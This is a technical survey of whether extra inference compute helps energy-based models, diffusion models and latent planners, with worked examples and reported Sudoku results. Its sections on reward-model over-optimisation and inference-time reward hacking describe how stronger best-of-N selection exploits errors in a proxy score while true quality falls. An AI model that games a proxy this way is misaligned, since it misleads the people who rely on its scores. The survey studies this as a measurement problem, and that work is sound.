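# Does more inference compute help energy-based transformers, diffusion models and latent planners?

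## Energies, descent and inference compute

Most neural networks answer in a single pass, using a fixed amount of arithmetic. A smaller group of systems answers by optimisation. They start from a guess, often random noise, and revise it step by step to lower a number, called the energy, that a trained network computes. To solve a Sudoku this way, a program fills the grid with noise, then repeatedly adjusts the entries to lower the energy the network assigns them, given the printed clues.

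Whoever runs the trained system can choose how much compute such a procedure uses, allowing ten revisions or a thousand and one starting guess or a hundred, without retraining. Test-time scaling is the change in performance as this compute budget grows. Performance may not improve, for reasons that lie in how these systems produce and score their answers.

### Energy and gradient descent on an answer

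An energy function E(x, y) takes an input x and a candidate answer y and returns one number, lower for a better match. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, a tutorial on the subject, mostly read the energy as an unnormalised probability:

p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)) / Z(x)

Low energy then means high probability. The partition function Z(x) sums exp(−E) over every possible answer so that the probabilities add up to one. Computing it is infeasible for a large answer space, but it depends only on x, so two answers to the same question can be compared by their energies alone. Z(x) can differ between questions, so a puzzle that ends at energy −4 is not necessarily better solved than another that ends at −2.

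To find a low-energy answer, one can run gradient descent on the answer itself while the network's weights stay fixed:

y(t+1) = y(t) − α ∇E(x, y(t))

Here ∇E is the gradient of the energy with respect to y, the direction in which the energy rises fastest. The minus sign moves the candidate downhill, and the step size α sets how far. For example, if E = ½(y − 3)² and the candidate starts at y = 0, every step with α = 0.5 halves the remaining distance to 3, so the candidate moves to 1.5, then 2.25, then 2.625. With α = 1 it reaches 3 in one step. With α = 2 it alternates between 0 and 6 forever, and with any larger value it diverges. With α = 0.5, the error after ten steps is about 0.003, so a hundred more steps would bring no noticeable gain.

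Dai and Du point out that ordinary one-pass prediction is a special case of energy minimization. If the energy is the squared distance between y and a network's output f(x), it is lowest at y = f(x), which one evaluation of the network finds. Extra computation can only help when the energy has a more complicated shape.

### Local minima, noise and restarts

Complicated energy landscapes have local minima, points lower than everything around them but not the lowest overall. Descent with small steps ends in whichever minimum lies downhill from its start, so the initial guess can decide the answer. The set of starting points that lead to a given minimum is called its basin of attraction.

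A learned energy over answers can have false minima, which are wrong answers with low energy where descent settles just as it would at a correct one. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) describes the same defect in the Hopfield network, a 1982 model of memory that stores patterns as minima of an energy and recalls them by moving downhill. A classical network of N neurons can hold roughly 0.14N random patterns. As the load nears that limit, interference between the patterns creates spurious states, stable minima that match no stored pattern.

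One remedy for getting stuck is to add random noise to each step, a procedure known as Langevin dynamics:

y(t+1) = y(t) − α ∇E(x, y(t)) + √(2α) ξ(t)

where ξ(t) is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise. The noise can carry a candidate out of a shallow basin. It also changes what the procedure computes. Run for long enough with very small steps, Langevin dynamics draws answers in proportion to exp(−E) and does not settle on the single lowest one. At practical step sizes the draws are somewhat biased. A Metropolis–Hastings test, which accepts or rejects each move partly according to the change in energy, removes the bias. A simpler remedy is to restart: run the descent from several different guesses and keep the result with the lowest energy.

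None of this corrects a badly learned energy function. Many training methods lower the energy of correct examples and raise it at other points, which they find by running a short, noisy descent from the data. These short runs stay near their starting points, so training this way rarely reaches or corrects minima far from the data, as Dai and Du note. A much longer descent at inference may well end in one of those minima.

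Another method, Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization (IREM), runs a fixed number of descent steps during training and penalises the squared distance between the result and the correct answer. Because the penalty applies only to the candidate's position after the last step, it does not ensure that the energy has a minimum there. Dai and Du warn that training with finitely many steps does not by itself guarantee that longer optimisation will help.

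### Diffusion models as a series of energies

Diffusion models, the standard technology for generating images, look different but rest on related mathematics. Training takes a clean example y₀ and mixes it with Gaussian noise ε at a randomly chosen noise level s:

y_s = a_s y₀ + σ_s ε

The network receives y_s and s and predicts ε. The best possible prediction is −σ_s times the gradient of the log density of the noisy data at that noise level. If we write this density as exp(−E(y, s)) divided by a constant, the gradient of its log is −∇E(y, s), so the best prediction is σ_s ∇E(y, s). A diffusion model therefore learns, in effect, the gradients of a series of energies, one for each noise level.

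Generation starts from pure noise and moves through progressively lower noise levels. Pham describes the process as a noisy descent on a landscape that changes along the way. At high noise, the landscape is smooth, with one broad basin. As the noise falls, the landscape sharpens and its minima move to the regions where the data are dense.

Although denoising resembles descent, it uses extra steps differently. Descent on a fixed energy can continue indefinitely, whereas a denoising run has a fixed start and end, so adding steps divides the same route more finely. As the number of steps grows, the sampler approaches the solution of a continuous-time equation, and the remaining error comes from the network and can't be reduced by adding steps.

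The other limit is that an ordinary diffusion network outputs a direction but no energy value, and nothing in its design forces these directions to be the slope of any energy. In practice, the model therefore provides no energy value for comparing two finished images or running a Metropolis–Hastings test. A designer can build the network to output a single number and differentiate it to get the direction. This requires an extra backward pass through the network, and according to Dai and Du, such models have so far reached comparable but not better image quality. To choose among diffusion samples, researchers therefore usually use a separate verifier, a model or function that scores the candidates.

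### Planning in a latent space

Latent planners, the remaining kind of system, choose actions, such as the movements a robot arm needs to make a scene match a goal photograph. They use a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in which an encoder f turns an observation, usually a camera image, into a list of numbers called a latent state. A predictor g takes a latent state and an action and outputs the expected next latent state, so the model never has to generate future pixels.

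To plan, a program encodes the current image x₀ and the goal image x_g, applies the predictor repeatedly to a candidate sequence of actions, and measures how far from the goal the last predicted state lies. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) writes the cost as

C(a₀, …, a_{T−1}) = ‖ẑ_T − f(x_g)‖², with ẑ₀ = f(x₀) and ẑ_{t+1} = g(ẑ_t, a_t)

and the plan is the action sequence that makes C smallest. This is the earlier set-up under other names: the two images are the input x, the action sequence is the answer y, and the latent distance is the energy.

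Because f and g are differentiable, a planner can run gradient descent on the actions. Many planners instead use the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples many action sequences, keeps the best few, and samples again around them. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) points out that CEM ranks its candidates only by the latent distance. After planning, the robot typically carries out only the first action, takes a new image and plans again.

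Papers define the latent cost differently. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) starts from the average squared difference over 256 image patches with 1,280 numbers each, which gives a patch of bare table the same weight as a patch showing the object to be moved. *Time-to-Goal* (2026) describes an implementation that adds up the distances of the last few predicted states, not just the final one. Latent costs reported in two papers may therefore not be the same quantity. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) also notes that the standard cost can have many local minima, which can make it hard to search.

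### Where the score comes from

The three families differ in what they revise and in where the number that guides them originates.

| Family | What inference revises | What it minimises | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based models, including energy-based transformers | The candidate answer | The learned energy E(x, y) | The model's own energy |
| Diffusion models for images or plans | A noisy image or trajectory | No explicit number while denoising; during search, the negative of a verifier's score | Usually an external verifier |
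| Latent planners | A sequence of actions | Squared distance between predicted final state and encoded goal | A latent distance |

The last column affects how to interpret a gain. When a model searches with its own energy, it gets no new information about the task at inference, so any improvement comes from better use of what it learned in training. An external verifier can add information that the generator lacks. For example, a program that checks the rules of Sudoku would improve the results of even a poor generator, given enough candidates, and part of the gain would come from the checker. Latent distance is hard to classify. It comes from the model's own encoder and predictor, but in the standard design it is not trained to measure progress towards a goal, and the designer chose it because it was simple and available.

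### Ways to spend the computation

Dai and Du distinguish two ways to use more inference compute. One can run more descent steps to refine each candidate, or restart descent more times to produce more candidates and use the energy to select among them. The second method is best-of-N, which produces N candidates and keeps the one with the best score, where the score may be the negative energy or a verifier's output. A thousand descent steps can make up one long run or a hundred runs of ten steps each.

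Best-of-N selection shifts the answers away from the generator's ordinary output by an amount that one can calculate. When scores are continuous, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, is log N − (N − 1)/N between the selected answers and that output. This is about 1.4 for ten candidates, 3.6 for a hundred and 5.9 for a thousand. The divergence grows with N, but beyond the first few candidates each tenfold increase in compute adds only about the same amount.

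Structured search is a third way to use the compute budget. It uses the scores of partial or early results to decide what to compute next, whereas best-of-N generates candidates independently and scores them only at the end. Beam search extends only the most promising partial answers, and tree search can also back up and try another branch. Parallel energy minimisation, a method by Oarga and Du that Dai and Du describe, keeps a population of candidates, copies or drops them using weights proportional to exp(−E), adds noise, and then moves each one a gradient step. CEM is also structured search, since each round of sampling depends on the scores from the previous round.

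### Growth, plateau and exploitation

Each of these procedures yields two curves as inference compute increases. One shows the score that the search optimises, and the other shows an independent measure such as puzzles solved, goals reached or human ratings of images. The first curve is not very informative, because the best of a hundred candidates cannot score worse than the best of the first ten.

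The outcome therefore depends on the second curve. In continued growth, the independent measure is still improving at the largest budget tested. In a plateau, more computation no longer improves it over a range of budgets. In exploitation, the score improves while the independent measure gets worse.

Dai and Du show that best-of-N behaves like sampling from the generator reweighted by the candidates' score ranks, with a temperature of 1/(N − 1). A larger N lowers the temperature, which gives the verifier more weight relative to the generator. This also gives more weight to an imperfect verifier's errors, which is a reason to expect best-of-N to exploit them.

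All three outcomes can come from one system. Suppose a generator produces the correct answer in 30% of its draws and a false minimum with even lower energy in 0.5%, while the energy ranks every other wrong answer below the correct one. Best-of-N with this energy is right 30% of the time with one candidate and about 92% with ten, so an experiment that stopped there would show strong scaling. Accuracy is still about 92% at fifteen candidates, but it falls to 61% at a hundred, because the search often finds the false minimum and selects it, and to less than 1% at a thousand. The average energy of the returned answer improves throughout.

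## Measuring the gain from extra computation

To find out whether a system shows growth, plateau or exploitation, an experimenter freezes the trained model, gives it the same problems at a series of increasing budgets, and plots both the energy and the independent measure against the budget. Step size, noise and the stopping rule should also stay fixed, because an experimenter who retunes the step size at each budget can't tell whether the tuning or the extra computation produced the gain. It helps to space the budgets by a constant factor (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) and to continue well past the point where the energy has almost stopped falling, because the independent measure can still change there.

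One pool of K candidates per problem is enough to estimate the expected quality of best-of-N for every N up to K. If the pool is sorted from worst score to best and N candidates are drawn at random without replacement, the candidate at rank i has the highest score with probability C(i−1, N−1)/C(K, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, because the other N − 1 must all rank below it. The expected quality is the sum of each candidate's true quality multiplied by this probability. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used an unbiased estimator of this kind in its experiments on language models. Estimates for N close to K depend on very few high-scoring candidates, so the pool should be several times larger than the largest N of interest.

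### A descent that passes the right answer

Suppose the true answer to a problem is 0, but a network has learned the energy E(y) = ½(y − 0.5)², which has its minimum at y = 0.5. As with the earlier quadratic energy, each descent step of size 0.5 halves the distance to the minimum. The table follows two runs, one from y = 8.5 and one from y = −7.5. Both start 8 units from the minimum, so they have the same energy at every step.

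| Steps | Energy (both runs) | Error from 8.5 | Error from −7.5 | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.008 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.00003 | 0.508 | 0.492 | 0.5 |

When the candidate starts at 8.5, its error falls and then plateaus at 0.5. When it starts at −7.5, it reaches the true answer at step 4 and then moves away, and its error climbs back to 0.5. This exploitation can't be detected from the energy, which keeps falling as the error rises.

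The mean error does not show this. It is flat from step 4 onwards because one run's error rises by exactly as much as the other's falls. The mean squared error equals 0.25 plus the squared distance to the minimum, so it keeps improving, though by less and less. The same two runs can therefore look like a plateau or like continued improvement, depending on the error measure. Counting how many answers got better and how many got worse between two budgets would show these opposite changes.

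Stopping at step 4 would improve the second run's result, but only someone who already knew the answer could choose that step. Stopping the first run at step 4 would leave it with an error of 1 instead of 0.5.

### The "System 2 Thinking" metric

Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, condense such a curve into a single percentage. Their models are energy-based models built as transformers, the network type behind most language models. They call the benefit of extra computation "System 2 Thinking", after the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate reasoning, and define it as

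STT(x, θ, F) = E_x [ P(x, θ, F) / P(x, θ, F₀) − 1 ]

Here P is the performance of model θ on input x with F function evaluations, F₀ is the smallest number of evaluations that yields a valid prediction, and E_x is the average over inputs. A value of 0.2 means that the model did 20% better than it does with F₀ evaluations.

The metric is a good test of whether a given model improves with more evaluations, for both text and images. It is a poor way to compare two models, because a low starting score inflates it. A model that goes from solving 10% of puzzles to 20% gains 100%. Another that goes from 60% to 75% gains only 25%, although it solves more puzzles at both budgets and improves by 15 percentage points rather than 10.

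The choice of F₀ matters in the same way. In the run from 8.5, the error falls by 89% (from 4.5 to 0.5) if one step counts as the minimum, but by only 67% if three steps do, even though the final answer is the same. This matters for energy-based transformers because Gladstone and colleagues trained the language models for their inference experiments with two or three descent steps. Such a model never stopped after one step in training, so if one step is the minimum, some of the later gain comes only from returning to the number of steps it was trained with.

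Read literally, the formula computes a ratio for each input and then averages the ratios, so the hardest inputs can dominate the result. Suppose extra steps raise the success rate on one problem from 1% to 10% and lower it on another from 80% to 60%. The relative changes are +900% and −25%, so the average gain by this metric is about 438%, even though the average success rate falls from 40.5% to 35%. The ratio is undefined for any problem the model never solves at F₀.

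The percentage also depends on the measurement scale. Language-model researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. A fall in perplexity from 100 to 80 is a 20% improvement, but the loss falls by only about 5%, from 4.61 to 4.38. The formula as written also gives improvements in perplexity a negative sign, so users have to flip it. Experimenters can avoid all these problems by publishing the absolute values at every budget.

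### What a descent step costs

Gladstone and colleagues plot the number of function evaluations (NFE) on the horizontal axis, counting one for each forward pass and therefore one for each descent step. This understates the computation, because a descent step runs the network forward to get the energy and then backward to get the gradient with respect to the candidate. A diffusion model that predicts the noise directly needs only the forward pass.

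A common estimate puts the forward pass of a transformer with P parameters at 2P floating-point operations (FLOPs) per token and the backward pass at 4P. About half of the backward pass computes gradients for the weights, which inference doesn't need. A descent step therefore costs roughly twice as much as a forward pass if the software skips those gradients, and three times as much if it does not. Choosing among candidates adds one more forward pass for each, to score its final position. If b is the cost of the backward pass in units of a forward pass, N candidates with T steps each cost

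N × (T(1 + b) + 1)

forward passes. Ten candidates with three steps each count as 30 NFE but cost between 70 and 100 forward passes. Where a comparison claims a hundredfold saving in forward passes, as that of Gladstone and colleagues with diffusion models on image denoising does, the correction changes little. It can reverse a comparison in which two methods differ by a factor of two.

Training takes even more computation because it has to differentiate through the descent. Gladstone and colleagues estimate 10P operations per token for one descent step, then double this to 20P because their text model processes both the observed tokens and the candidate predictions. An ordinary transformer needs 6P, so training with one descent step takes about 3.3 times as much computation, and training with two takes about 6.7 times as much. They say these figures are approximate and differ at inference.

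Total computation also differs from waiting time, because candidates can be generated in parallel on enough hardware but descent steps must run one after another. An external verifier adds computation for every candidate it scores, and it may be a larger network than the generator.

### Baselines with the same budget

A rising curve shows that extra computation helps the model being tested. Whether descent is a good use of that computation depends on how much other methods would gain from the same amount. Gladstone and colleagues compare their language models with the Transformer++, a strong standard recipe for transformers. It makes one forward pass per token, and its line is flat because the design cannot apply more computation to a token. They defend the comparison by arguing that ordinary transformers lack the ability to vary computation per prediction. They also found that models this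 small did not benefit from chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer.

Three descent steps take about as much compute as six to nine forward passes. The most obvious alternative is to use that compute to run a transformer with six to nine times as many parameters, or to average the predictions of several transformers. Such a baseline can also improve as the compute budget grows, so descent is the better use of compute only if it beats the baseline at the same budget.

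The comparison should also account for training compute. According to *Transformers Energized*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, the energy-based transformers needed about ten times as many FLOPs as ordinary transformers to reach the same perplexity, although their perplexity improved 3% faster per additional FLOP. A baseline of the same size trained with much less compute is therefore easier to beat.

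### Selection by energy and selection by an oracle

When a system generates several candidates per problem, the result depends on how one is chosen. In oracle selection, the experimenter picks the best candidate using the independent measure, such as an answer key. This measures how often the candidates include a good answer, and no other selection method can score higher on the same candidates. Because no answer key exists in actual use, the oracle result doesn't show how well the system would perform there.

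The gap can be large. Take the earlier generator that is right in 30% of its draws, but raise the share of false minima from 0.5% to 1%, which leaves 69% ordinary wrong answers. The energy still ranks false minima best, then right answers, then ordinary wrong ones. Best-of-N returns a right answer when the pool contains at least one right answer and no false minimum. The chance of no false minimum is 0.99^N, and the chance that all N candidates are ordinary wrong answers is 0.69^N, so the accuracy is

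0.99^N − 0.69^N

An oracle succeeds whenever the pool contains a right answer, with probability 1 − 0.7^N.

| Candidates N | Accuracy, selection by energy | Accuracy, oracle selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 64% | 66% |
| 10 | 88% | 97% |
| 30 | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | over 99.9% |

With up to three candidates, selecting by energy is nearly as accurate as selecting with the answer key (oracle selection). Accuracy with energy selection peaks at N = 10, where false minima already cause most of the remaining failures. An experiment that used oracle selection would show near-perfect scaling at any budget and no sign of the collapse in accuracy after that peak.

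Rare false minima are also hard to notice in advance. Someone who inspects fifty single answers from this generator has a 60% chance of seeing none. Real energies can behave this way. In Gladstone and colleagues' less-trained language models, the best of ten candidates was occasionally worse than the best of two.

Some tasks have a legitimate oracle that needs no answer key and can run in deployment, such as the Sudoku rule-checker mentioned earlier. On these tasks, the baselines should also be able to use the oracle.

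### The over-optimisation curves for reward models

Researchers have measured the rise and fall of best-of-N performance most thoroughly in language models. A reward model is a network trained on human preferences to score a language model's responses, and the negative of its score serves as an energy. Gao and colleagues studied how the true quality of responses changes as selection by a reward model becomes stronger. Enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised responses against a proxy and recorded the gold model's scores.

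They expressed the strength of optimisation as d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original language model's output. For best-of-N, that divergence is the log N − (N − 1)/N given earlier. With the gold score of the original model set to zero, these curves fitted the data:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights, so only the best-of-N curve describes computation spent at inference. In its formula, α is the initial rate of gain and β sets how quickly errors in the proxy reduce that gain. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing data up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000 and found agreement, so the form predicted results that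 were not used to choose it.

Gao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error in the proxy. If the proxy equals the true quality X plus independent, normally distributed noise Z, the expected true gain is the proxy's gain times Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)), so with equal variances half of the gain is real. This noise makes the curve less steep but never makes it fall. A decline requires a more systematic error in the proxy, and they attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. Larger proxies had a smaller β. A larger language model gained less from the selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

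The formula is an empirical fit and does not fit every energy. In the example with 1% false minima, accuracy peaks at N = 10 and returns to its starting value of 30% at about N = 120. A curve of the form d(α − βd) with the same peak would not return to its starting value until about N = 740. A discrete group of false minima lowers accuracy much faster than the smoother errors in Gao and colleagues' reward models. Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL divergence to compare different optimisation methods, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for a similar effect. There is no reason to expect their best-of-N curve to describe descent steps. Their experiments used a reward model as the judge, so they do not measure any mismatch between this gold model and what people want.

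*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later tested the curves on methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The measure of quality was the win rate as judged by GPT-4, and the reinforcement-learning form fitted it with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, replace the fitted formula for best-of-N with an exact one. Rank all possible responses by proxy score and let u be the percentile, from 0 to 1. The best of N has percentile u with density N u^(N−1). If r(u) is the average true quality at that percentile, the expected quality is

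∫ r(u) N u^(N−1) du

The effect of adding candidates therefore depends on the shape of r. In the false-minimum example, r is 1 between 0.69 and 0.99 and 0 elsewhere, so the integral equals 0.99^N − 0.69^N. Setting its derivative with respect to N to zero gives the best number of candidates.

From this set-up Khalaf and colleagues derive a theorem that true quality either moves in one direction as N grows or turns exactly once. It can therefore improve steadily, rise and then fall, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. They state the theorem for any bounded, non-negative true quality, but it does not hold in every such case. Suppose right answers occupy the 50th to 60th and the 99th to 99.9th percentiles of the proxy's ranking, and every other candidate is wrong. Accuracy is then 0.6^N − 0.5^N + 0.999^N − 0.99^N. It rises from 11% at one candidate to 13% at two, falls to 8%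 at seven, climbs to 70% at 250 and drops to 37% at a thousand. The theorem does hold when true quality rises and then falls along the proxy's ranking. Unless that is known to be the case, a decline at moderate N does not prove that larger budgets won't help.

In the experiments, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters produced 12,600 responses to each prompt. Small proxy reward models, some trained with a quarter of the preference labels corrupted, scored the responses to 800 prompts. In some runs, the gold model's score rose and then fell as selection by the proxy grew stronger. When a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, it was best not to use the proxy to select responses.

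Khalaf and colleagues also tested a softer rule that draws a candidate with probability proportional to exp(λ × score), so that the choice depends less on the proxy when λ is smaller. With a well-chosen λ, quality stayed at its peak as N grew. Finding that λ, or the best N, requires a sample of true scores from the same independent measure that the test requires.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also changes the selection rule, lowering the scores of candidates that look unlike the reward model's training data. In its experiments, accuracy with ordinary best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while the cautious version kept improving. Whether accuracy falls thus depends on both the score and how the search uses it, so a result for plain best-of-N may not hold for a search that discounts the scores of unfamiliar candidates.

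## Descent steps on learned energies for puzzles

Puzzles are convenient for measuring the effect of extra descent steps because a short program can check the answers. The work began in 2022 with IREM, which trains an energy function by running descent on it. Du, Mao and Tenenbaum (2024), in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion*, found IREM slow and unstable to train because it requires differentiating through the whole descent. The resulting energy function can also have many local minima. Their method, iterative reasoning through energy diffusion (IRED), trains without the long descent and uses ten energy landscapes instead of one.

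### IRED's ten landscapes

IRED borrows the noise levels of diffusion models, but its network outputs an energy E_k(x, y) for each level k. As in diffusion training, the program adds noise ε to a correct answer y*, and it adjusts the slope of the energy to match that noise:

denoising loss = ‖∇E_k(x, ỹ) − ε‖², with ỹ = √(1 − σ_k²) y* + σ_k ε

This sets the slope of the energy around the correct answer. It does not control how low the energy is elsewhere, so a wrong answer could still have the lowest energy of all. A contrastive loss therefore compares the correct answer with a deliberately corrupted copy:

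contrastive loss = −log( e^(−E⁺) / (e^(−E⁺) + e^(−E⁻)) )

Here E⁺ is the energy of the correct answer and E⁻ is the energy of the corrupted answer, with the same noise added to both answers. The loss is 0.69 when the two energies are equal and 0.05 when E⁻ is three units higher than E⁺.

To solve a puzzle, IRED starts from pure noise on the smoothest energy landscape and takes T descent steps, keeping a step only if it lowers the energy. It then rescales the candidate and continues on the next, sharper landscape. Unlike an ordinary denoising run, which follows a fixed sequence of steps, IRED can take more descent steps at each noise level if the user chooses a larger T. VFScale, a later method, adds a tree search to energies of this kind.

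### Familiar and harder Sudokus

Du and colleagues trained IRED on Sudoku boards with 31 to 42 given digits, then tested it on similar boards and on a harder set with 17 to 34. IRED solved 99.4% of the similar boards and 62.1% of the harder ones, compared with 93.5% and 24.6% for IREM. Raising T increased accuracy sharply on the harder set but only slightly on the similar boards. Their ablations, which add one component at a time, show how large the effect is.

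| Version of IRED | Familiar boards | Harder boards |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy updates, as in a diffusion model | 97.0% | 35.0% |
| Gradient descent, one step per landscape | 98.8% | 45.1% |
| Several steps per landscape | 99.3% | 59.7% |
| Several steps and the contrastive loss | 99.4% | 62.1% |

Taking several steps per landscape raised accuracy by 14.6 percentage points on the harder boards and by 0.5 on the familiar ones, where there was almost no room to improve. The extra steps removed about 27% of the remaining errors on the harder boards and 42% on the familiar ones. The larger gain on the harder boards therefore reflects how many more errors there were to fix, and the curve does not show that descent is especially suited to unfamiliar problems.

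Results on other tasks seem similar. In a shortest-path test, taking several steps per landscape raised accuracy from 80.7% to 88.6% on graphs of the size used in training and from 79.1% to 87.9% on larger ones. In matrix inversion, going from 10 to 40 steps lowered the error on harder problems by only about 2%, from 0.2110 to 0.2063, though Du and colleagues call this a substantial improvement.

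More than a third of the harder Sudokus remained unsolved. Du and colleagues found that the network sometimes gave an invalid board a lower energy than the true solution, but they don't say how often. A longer descent can't be expected to help on those puzzles, since the correct answer doesn't have the lowest energy.

### Energy-Based Reasoners

Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Reasoners*, run the descent on a latent state instead of on the answer. The state z of an Energy-Based Reasoner (EBR) holds one vector for each cell of the puzzle. A small transformer computes the energy E(z; x), and a linear readout turns z into digits. Each step adds noise, moves downhill and rescales the vectors to a fixed length, an operation written here as Π:

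z̃ = z + σξ, then z ← Π( z̃ − α ∇E(z̃; x) )

On Sudoku, training runs the descent in up to four segments. The program differentiates only through the last seven steps of each segment, which limits the memory it needs. It draws the number of steps (usually between 15 and 21) and the step size at random for each segment, to keep the energy from depending on one exact schedule.

IREM's kind of training does not guarantee a minimum at the correct answer, so EBR adds a convergence loss. Let r be the average relative change of the state over the last few steps. The program converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

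p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(δ − r)/κ))

On Sudoku, δ is 0.25 and κ is 0.05, so a state that changes by 5% per step gets a score p of 0.98 and one that changes by 45% gets 0.02. The loss is −log p if the decoded answer is correct and −log(1 − p) if it is wrong. The loss is therefore close to zero when the state settles on a correct board and about 4 when it settles on a wrong one, which pushes the network to settle on correct answers.

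It also gives a natural stopping rule, which ends a run at inference when the norm of the energy gradient falls below a threshold. If there are several runs, the program returns the answer with the lowest energy.

Chen and colleagues tested the contribution of each part with single training runs. The base version solved 98.96% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of hard boards. When they removed the energy head and let the network output the next state directly, accuracy fell to 60.05%. This training recipe therefore depends heavily on the energy, but the drop overstates the advantage over models without one. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a larger network that also updates a latent state repeatedly but has no energy, reaches 87.4% with its own recipe.

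Removing the convergence loss lowered accuracy to 45.32%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to overfitting when training has no halting signal. Replacing it with a learned halting signal, as in TRM, gave 92.42%, about 6.5 points lower than with the convergence loss. Using a fixed step size lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

### Steps and samples on Sudoku-Extreme

The main EBR results cover 422,786 test puzzles and three training runs. Each iteration here is a segment of 21 descent steps, so 64 iterations, sixteen times as many as in training, take 1,344 steps.

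| Iterations | 1 sample | 3 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92.04% | 98.21% | 99.15% | 99.57% |
| 16 | 96.83% | 99.37% | 99.69% | 99.81% |
| 32 | 98.74% | 99.73% | 99.84% | 99.89% |
| 64 | 99.41% | 99.85% | 99.90% | 99.92% |

With one sample, successive doublings of the iterations add 4.8, 1.9 and 0.7 points. The gains get smaller as the score approaches its maximum, but errors fall more steadily, by 60%, 60% and 53%. The score is still improving at the largest budget tested.

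Steps and samples are nearly interchangeable. One sample with 64 steps solves 99.41% of the puzzles, and eight samples with 8 steps each solve 99.57% using the same amount of computation. The eight short runs would finish sooner on parallel hardware.

Most puzzles need far fewer than 64 iterations. With a gradient threshold of 0.2, runs stopped after 5.6 iterations on average, which cut computation by a factor of 10.8 without changing accuracy. Running every puzzle for eight iterations solved only 92.04%, even though eight is above that average, because some puzzles need more. Raising the threshold to 1 still gave 99.41% single-sample accuracy, but at 5 accuracy fell to 74%, with large differences between training runs.

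Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026), in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models*, retrained EBR from its published code and confirmed the main result, reaching 99.85% with five samples. The stopping rule accepted a wrong board in 0.21% of the runs it stopped. Since 0.69% of all runs ended with a wrong answer, the descent had come to rest in roughly three in ten of the errors. In the others it was still moving when it reached the step limit, so only those could benefit from more steps.

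### Little room to see exploitation

Chen and colleagues compared selection by lowest energy with oracle selection on Sudoku-Extreme and found the curves close together. Choosing the lowest energy also beat choosing the run that had converged best. This is good evidence that the energy ranks these candidates well, but a test where accuracy is already near 100% can't reveal much exploitation. If 0.59% of single samples are wrong, five samples include a wrong one for at most about 3% of puzzles, so selection would still be about 97% accurate even if every wrong board had lower energy than every right one.

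After eight iterations, one sample in twelve is wrong, so selection has more room to help, and choosing among five samples still gives 99.15% accuracy. But many of those wrong boards probably come from unfinished runs. In Chen and colleagues' plots, wrong boards have higher energies and larger gradients than solved ones, which makes them easy to reject. A wrong board that has settled at a low energy, a false minimum, is harder to reject, but this learned energy produces few of these. Nobody has reported results for choosing among hundreds or thousands of EBR samples, where rare false minima would begin to matter.

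The retrained models give a small hint of exploitation in graph colouring, where neighbouring vertices must get different colours. Hoover and colleagues tested 255 graphs with eight vertices. One EBR sample per graph left no conflicts, but the lowest-energy answer among 20 samples left 2.7 conflicting edges on average over three training runs. The standard deviation of 4.6 fits one model with eight conflicts and two with none. On ten-vertex graphs, selecting the lowest-energy answer also increased conflicts, but by less than one edge. When the task was to place ten queens on a 10 × 10 board, however, selection improved accuracy from 99.31% to 99.99%. The graph-colouring result may be an accident of a single training run, since Chen and colleagues' own models had no conflicts with either one sample or 20.

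EBR's reported advantage over GRAM, a model that samples different latent trajectories without an energy, also disappeared after the retraining. Chen and colleagues reported that 20 EBR samples found 92.0% of the distinct solutions to the 10 × 10 queens problems, against 57.5% for GRAM. They took the second figure from the GRAM paper, which counts solutions differently. When Hoover and colleagues scored both models with the same program, EBR found 92.5% and GRAM 92.9%.

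### Convergence without an energy

*Equilibrium Reasoners* (EqR; Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) helps separate the effect of the energy from the effect of repetition, because its network has no energy and computes the next latent state directly, z ← f(z; x). The residual ‖f(z; x) − z‖ measures progress and is zero at a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged. Training starts from random states and adds a little noise at each iteration so that many starting points lead to the same correct answer.

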